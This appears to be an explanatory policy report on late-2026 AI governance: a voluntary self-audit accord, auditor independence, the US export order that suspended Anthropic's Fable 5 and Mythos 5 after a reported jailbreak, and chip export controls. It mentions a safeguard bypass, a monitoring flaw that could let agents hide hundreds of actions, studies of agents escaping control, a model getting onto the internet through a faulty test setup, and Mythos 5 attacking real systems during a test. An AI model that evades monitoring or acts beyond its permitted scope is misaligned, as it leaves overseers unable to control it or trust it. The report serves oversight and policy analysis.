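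The structure comes from corporate finance, where a company has controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. Copying it is sensible because some of OpenAI's trouble in July came from information that never reached the leaders handling the response. A board committee in direct contact with the auditors might have learned about the message board from them. The accord also covers training, so it would apply to models that a company never releases.

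The differences from finance matter more, though. Accountants check books against public accounting rules, and a company that deceives them can end up in court. The accord's signatories will meet to work out their own standards, and auditors will test whether the controls operate "as intended", meaning as the company intended. The reports go to the board, none of the four layers requires publishing them, and there are no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over it, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

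Some of the promised steps were things the companies already did or had already promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking disclosures. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law.

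The accord was vague about timing until officials met the six companies on 3 December. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters and carried by CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls into effect by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance.

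The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, who will arrive a month before the standards are due. An experienced auditor could tell a company that its draft standards are too vague to check, but the companies may also pick auditors before anyone knows what the auditors will have to do.

A company that breaks its accord commitments might still face legal consequences under state law. If it includes them in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, SB 53 obliges it to keep them. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards.

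### Who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it

Under both schemes the developer chooses its auditor. Illinois forbids an auditor to have a financial interest in the company, which presumably rules out owning its shares. The ban can hardly cover audit fees, since the act requires the developer to hire an auditor. An auditor that depends on having its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can also choose a firm known for leniency.

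METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Its reviews of Anthropic suggest that this arrangement leaves it free to criticize the company bluntly. But donations would probably not pay for yearly audits of every large developer.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to developers. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. The piece responds to a September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of ongoing access as employees, and compared them with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social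 ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

Gyges seems to be wrong that the reviewers are friendly, because friendly reviewers would hardly have published METR's verdicts of October and November. He is right that they lack authority. A bank cannot turn away its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Anthropic deserves credit for not doing so, but another company might, and outsiders would not necessarily hear about a review that a company had suppressed.

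Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One existing model is New York's requirement that large developers cover a share of their regulator's costs. A state could collect a similar levy for audits and assign the auditors itself, so that developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly.

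Brundage and colleagues think government-run audits would work badly as the main system, because most governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. The state would set minimum requirements for competence and independence, accredit firms and punish negligent ones. CAISI's troubles in 2026 support keeping some of the expertise outside government.

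### Few auditors and no agreed standard

Few people know how to audit AI developers, and the strictest independence rules would exclude many of them. The 2028 start in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState, while the accord leaves four weeks.

METR's November assessment of one company took about 11 weeks and concentrated on a few questions. At that pace, a team could finish four such assessments a year, fewer than the six companies that signed the accord. A single review can also cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape control. An evaluator that works with several developers can compare them and pass on good ideas, but its mistakes can affect all of them,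 as happened when Irregular's faulty setup let both Anthropic's and Meta's models onto the internet.

Consortia could help, with one firm examining security, another the model and a third the company's governance. Automated checks would save labour on routine matters. Both would take time to develop, so if legislators required AAL-2 audits of every developer next year, many would probably be AAL-1 audits labelled as AAL-2.

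Auditing could grow more easily if auditors agreed on what to measure. The two cheating benchmarks differ on something fairly concrete, and it is much harder to define when a company's monitoring is good enough or a risk is low enough. METR and Anthropic have twice reached the same verdict from different evidence. Published assurance levels would at least stop a company from presenting a brief look at one product as a clean bill of health, but they do not settle what counts as adequate. If the companies alone decide that, audits could easily become the checkbox exercise that Brundage and colleagues fear, and if a legislature fixes it in detail, the test may be obsolete before the first audit. Letting auditors choose their own measures and requiring them to defend those choices in public is probably the best available compromise.

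### What the public gets to read

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to pilot embedded evaluation. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on site. They found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

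Anthropic's terms in November were better, though it redacted heavily. METR could tell readers whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an exact account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

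That is a reasonable argument for withholding details of how to speed up AI research, but a poor reason for hiding the existence of a flaw, the auditor's overall conclusion or a company's refusal to hand something over. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator, and a redacted version to everyone else. Illinois will publish a redacted report, and the attorney general, who receives the audit, will at least have the power to sue. Under the accord, the report goes no further than the board. METR's right to disclose that something is missing places almost no burden on a company, and a law could easily require it for every audit. Without it, readers cannot tell whether an audit found no problems or the company removed them from the report.

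## The US export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. The order lasted 18 days and was the government's first use of export controls to stop an AI model that the public was already using. An auditor, by contrast, can criticise a developer's safeguards but cannot take its model off the market.

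### From launch to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use such models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

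Officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company, as cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but provided no further details.

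Anthropic did not take the models down, and the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the letter, but Axios reports that they were given in the earlier phone call. If Axios is right, the government made a request before it issued the order.

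Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June. The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but it did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

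On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The table shows who could use each model.

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

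### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sharing controlled technology within the United States with anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident also counts as an export, called a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats that as an export to China.

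BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a licence for any transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

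Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick claimed. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a rule that lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking ability gives that finding some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners. The risk that Chinese intelligence might use Fable does not obviously justify barring people from countries such as Canada.

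The harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control. A control on the model's weights fits the law best, but customers never receive the weights, so it would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. A control on dangerous outputs could be defended, since code for a cyberattack could count as "technology", but the letter named the two models and no particular outputs. That leaves access to the models, where the government's case is weakest. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it.

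Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates this argument, noting that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the original. This comparison may understate the risk of distillation, which can be fairly cheap. Even so, that risk would justify a limit on bulk querying much better than a ban on a single question from a programmer in Toronto. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written with the text available, considers it a stretch, and on remote access the essay seems right.

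On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the question of whether the government had the power to issue it may stay open until Commerce issues a similar one.

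### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not cover American citizens or permanent residents, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Knowing a customer's location would not have helped much, because the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris. Corporate accounts were just as difficult, since many American companies have foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, and Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could apply for individual licences, but the licensing system handles particular transactions and could hardly have vetted a chatbot's users.

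Officials may well have wanted this result. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while the government assessed them. That fits the 1 p.m. phone call, in which the government asked for a complete withdrawal rather than a filter on foreigners. Commerce can control exports but has no general power to recall software from American customers. If the report is accurate, the rule about foreigners was a legal means of withdrawing the models from Americans too, which no statute clearly allowed.

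Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview, an older version, to about 200 organisations, and some of them kept access after the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. Officials gave several explanations elsewhere. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said the government issued the order "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).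 Rozenshtein quotes Sacks' claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anonymous sources gave a more alarming reason for the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

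By Sacks' account, the order should have ended once Anthropic repaired the safeguard, while by the other official's account it should have ended once the government repaired its own systems. Lutnick justified lifting the order by citing Anthropic's progress and safeguards, which fits Sacks' account better.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that thousands of hours of testing, including by the US government and Britain's AISI, had found no universal jailbreak.

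By 30 June Anthropic had tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Anthropic's later post disclosed that Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it.

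Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had obtained, which was little. The government was worried about the dangerous abilities the safeguard was meant to block, and a minor bypass might have been a sign of more serious ones. But Anthropic had said publicly that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If any bypass is enough to withdraw a model, no developer can release a strong one. The government therefore needed evidence that this bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities, or probably would, and it has not published any.

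Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. CAISI has not published an assessment that would settle the matter. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the 1 p.m. demand, which is long enough to confirm that a jailbreak works but probably not to determine its scope.

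Commerce did not publish the letter either. Reporters obtained it, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). They asked which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift it. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review, because "is informed" letters don't require one. His explanation covers the military-intelligence rule but does not seem to cover the interim-control power, which was the ground the members had asked about.

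### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic will look for security risks and deal with them, help the government to set standards for releasing these models and later ones, and report malicious activity to it. The company's own announcement goes into more detail:

- **Access before release.** Government partners get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
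- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse, notify officials, share its new safeguards for testing, and send its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** It will help to write a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

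Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The promises to test safeguards as well as models, and to pay for part of the computing, look like the larger additions.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A scale like this would have helped in June, when officials and the company agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about whether it mattered. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. But the developers writing the scale have an interest in low scores.

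The commitments are voluntary in form, but the letter reserves the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The exact terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a failure. Relations nonetheless improved quickly. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who helped negotiate the settlement, rather than to Amodei. In September, Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

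Kessler made it clear that the lesson was also meant for other companies. He told the committee that the industry now knows BIS can restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignores the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

### Whether the order reduced the danger

The order had the most effect on misuse by customers. For 18 days no criminal could use Fable 5 through an ordinary account. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and in the company's own tests one of them, Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit code as Fable did in Amazon's report. The more lasting change is a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the classifier makes sense as protection against the technique leading to something worse, but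 does much less to prevent the behaviour that Amazon reported.

The order's effect on theft and copying is harder to identify. It kept the weights from Anthropic's foreign staff, which might slightly reduce the risk of an insider stealing them, but Rozenshtein points out that it could also have shut out researchers whom the company needed to fix the problem. The order set no security standard for the weights, and a licence requirement does not stop thieves. The shutdown stopped rivals from collecting Fable's answers to train their own models, but only until 1 July, and Anthropic already prohibited access from inside China.

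The order did not cover accidents inside Anthropic, because the company's American staff could keep using both models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. No foreign customer was involved in that incident.

The order could not affect open-weight release either, since neither model is open. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as numbered machines that inspectors can trace. That is too sweeping, because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in an evening. The argument is stronger for the models' abilities. If Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, requiring Anthropic to get a licence does not keep those abilities from anyone.

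### The cost to allies

Britain lost access to both models along with everyone else. The order interrupted AISI's evaluation of them, one of the few outside checks on the models that worried the US government. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Administration officials said any relaxation would probably apply worldwide. The EU had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic, received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

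The end of the licence requirement did not fully restore access to Mythos 5. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which Glasswing partners could have the model. On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks about access (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the model by 10 September, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). By then, access to its successor was also limited. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that AISI did not get to test the new model before release and that ENISA had no access to it either. It is unclear how much of this was due to the US government and how much to Anthropic's caution, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to be cautious after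 its best product was shut down over foreign access.

European politicians concluded that their countries should depend less on American models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it showed the need for "sovereign AI capability". Few countries can build a frontier model, though, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* expects some to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If so, the order could move foreign users from models that an American company can monitor to ones that nobody can switch off. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared emergency.

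### Was it justified?

The best argument for the order is that waiting could have done more harm than acting. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's version, in which the government stops the transfer first and settles the technical merits later. If officials were wrong, Anthropic and its customers lost a few weeks, but if they were right, waiting might have let attackers use the model to break into systems all over the world, which nobody could undo. By the administration's account, it had already asked the company to act, without success, and the executive order signed ten days earlier gave it no power to insist. The letter needed neither the company's consent nor a court's approval, and it worked in less than five hours, about a day after Amazon raised the alarm. Anthropic itself agrees that the government should be able to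 block an unsafe release, and days before the letter, Amodei wrote that the government should have this power over models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

This argument holds for the first weekend but weakens after that. By 15 June the government had Amazon's report, its own testing centre and a team of Anthropic's engineers on site. It kept Fable 5 off the market for another two weeks without publishing its evidence or the conditions for lifting the order.

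The critics' strongest objection is that developers cannot tell how to avoid the same treatment. An official told Axios that other models did not "surpass the bar that Mythos set" and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. The government has not published a measure of that bar. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter of 30 June provides no criteria for bringing back the controls, and no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had even less protection, since they lost the product without warning and had no part in the talks. The firm now advises companies to address sudden government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts for AI services.

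Secrecy also made the order look like revenge. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company as unconstitutional. That ruling proves nothing about the export order, but because the government published neither its criteria nor its evidence, it can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government about their models, which would damage the voluntary testing that Washington relies on.

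A fairer procedure could have kept most of the order's speed. The emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce secretary stop a model at once, and a provisional order could last 45 days, well over the 18 days this order lasted. But under the Act, Anthropic would have received reasons and could have demanded a fast hearing, and Lutnick would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. That finding would have been hard to support, because other models already on the market could match the jailbreak's reported results.

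## Export controls on chips and model weights

The June order withheld two finished models. Most American export controls on AI apply much earlier, to the chips a rival would need to train its own models. These controls aim to keep certain countries, above all China, from getting enough computing power to build strong models, and they do not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

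### How chip controls work

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) starts the controls at a TPP of 4,800. The threshold is lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise link several small chips to do the work of a big one.

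Until November 2026, exports of these chips to about 40 countries needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Sales anywhere in the world also needed one if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and they still apply once a chip is built into a server.

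BIS can presume that it will refuse licences for a type of sale, or it can judge each application on its merits. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can often get without one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department postponed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre.

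The case for controlling chips is partly practical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while computing power is physical. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count chips, measure their speed and stop shipments. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Training a frontier model takes many of these chips, and the compute used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. A country that cannot buy enough chips should therefore get a given model later than its rivals.

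This argument holds only while strong models need a lot of compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes this, although it bases its system of international rules on chip access.

### The 2022 rules and the short life of the weights rule

BIS introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. A year later, it extended the controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The 2023 rule was not explicit about whether this included chips sent to a data centre in Malaysia that rents them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and many companies assumed that it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of American AI chips.

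In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and everyone else could buy up to a limit.

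The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including some trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Open-weight models were exempt, which was sensible because a licence cannot keep a file from China once anyone can download it. The rule would mostly have governed where American companies could store their weights, for example in a foreign data centre. Requiring a licence would not have stopped anyone from stealing the weights. If Kaplan's figures are right, the rule would also not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

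Several American technology firms objected that the rule impeded their business without addressing the security problem, though some AI companies supported it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule because it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 2025). The older chip controls stayed in force. BIS formally removed the weights control in November 2026, so the United States now has no general licence requirement for the weights of powerful models. It can still send a letter requiring a single company to get a licence, as it did in June.

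### The American position at the end of 2026

American policy on chips for China loosened and then tightened within a year. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which was no longer its best chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include capping a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to American users. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. A laboratory in the United States tests the chips, and the government charges a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

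Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government limited the imports. By August it was letting in only small numbers, licensed case by case (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. At full speed, 600,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, though a real training run would take several times longer. For a while, Beijing's import policy, rather than American law, was the main obstacle to a much larger Chinese computing stock.

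Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped selling them, but gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the sales.

#### Renting chips abroad

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed most of the rental route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will give companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones. A centre that already provides this much has 90 days to get a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

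The limit of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, 750 chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run needs. A low limit makes it harder to assemble a large run from many small rentals, but it also affects customers with no such plans. A data centre may rent out more without a licence if the customer uses the chips only for a system that recommends products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

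Exports of the chips themselves now need licences for five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, destination and owners for each transaction.

Like the June order, the rule may be vulnerable in court because BIS had long advised that remote use of computing power is not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. The government's position is a little stronger than in June, because it is now attaching conditions to hardware that it already controls.

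BIS also says that some rentals were illegal before the rule, a position that surprised the industry. WilmerHale interprets this claim as covering cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused the Commerce Department of delaying tighter controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

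Congress may go further. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include three bills in the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, the Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

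### China's draft controls

China is preparing its own controls, mainly on models and know-how. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

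For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any model that meets one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists them as:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights;
- "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

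The familiar compute threshold would currently cover no Chinese models, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The parameter test is better at identifying strong Chinese models. Because Chinese developers are short of chips, they often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each answer, and a count of operations understates how strong these models are. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, have more than two trillion parameters. The top-ten test is the vaguest, because ranking organisations disagree and the draft does not name one.

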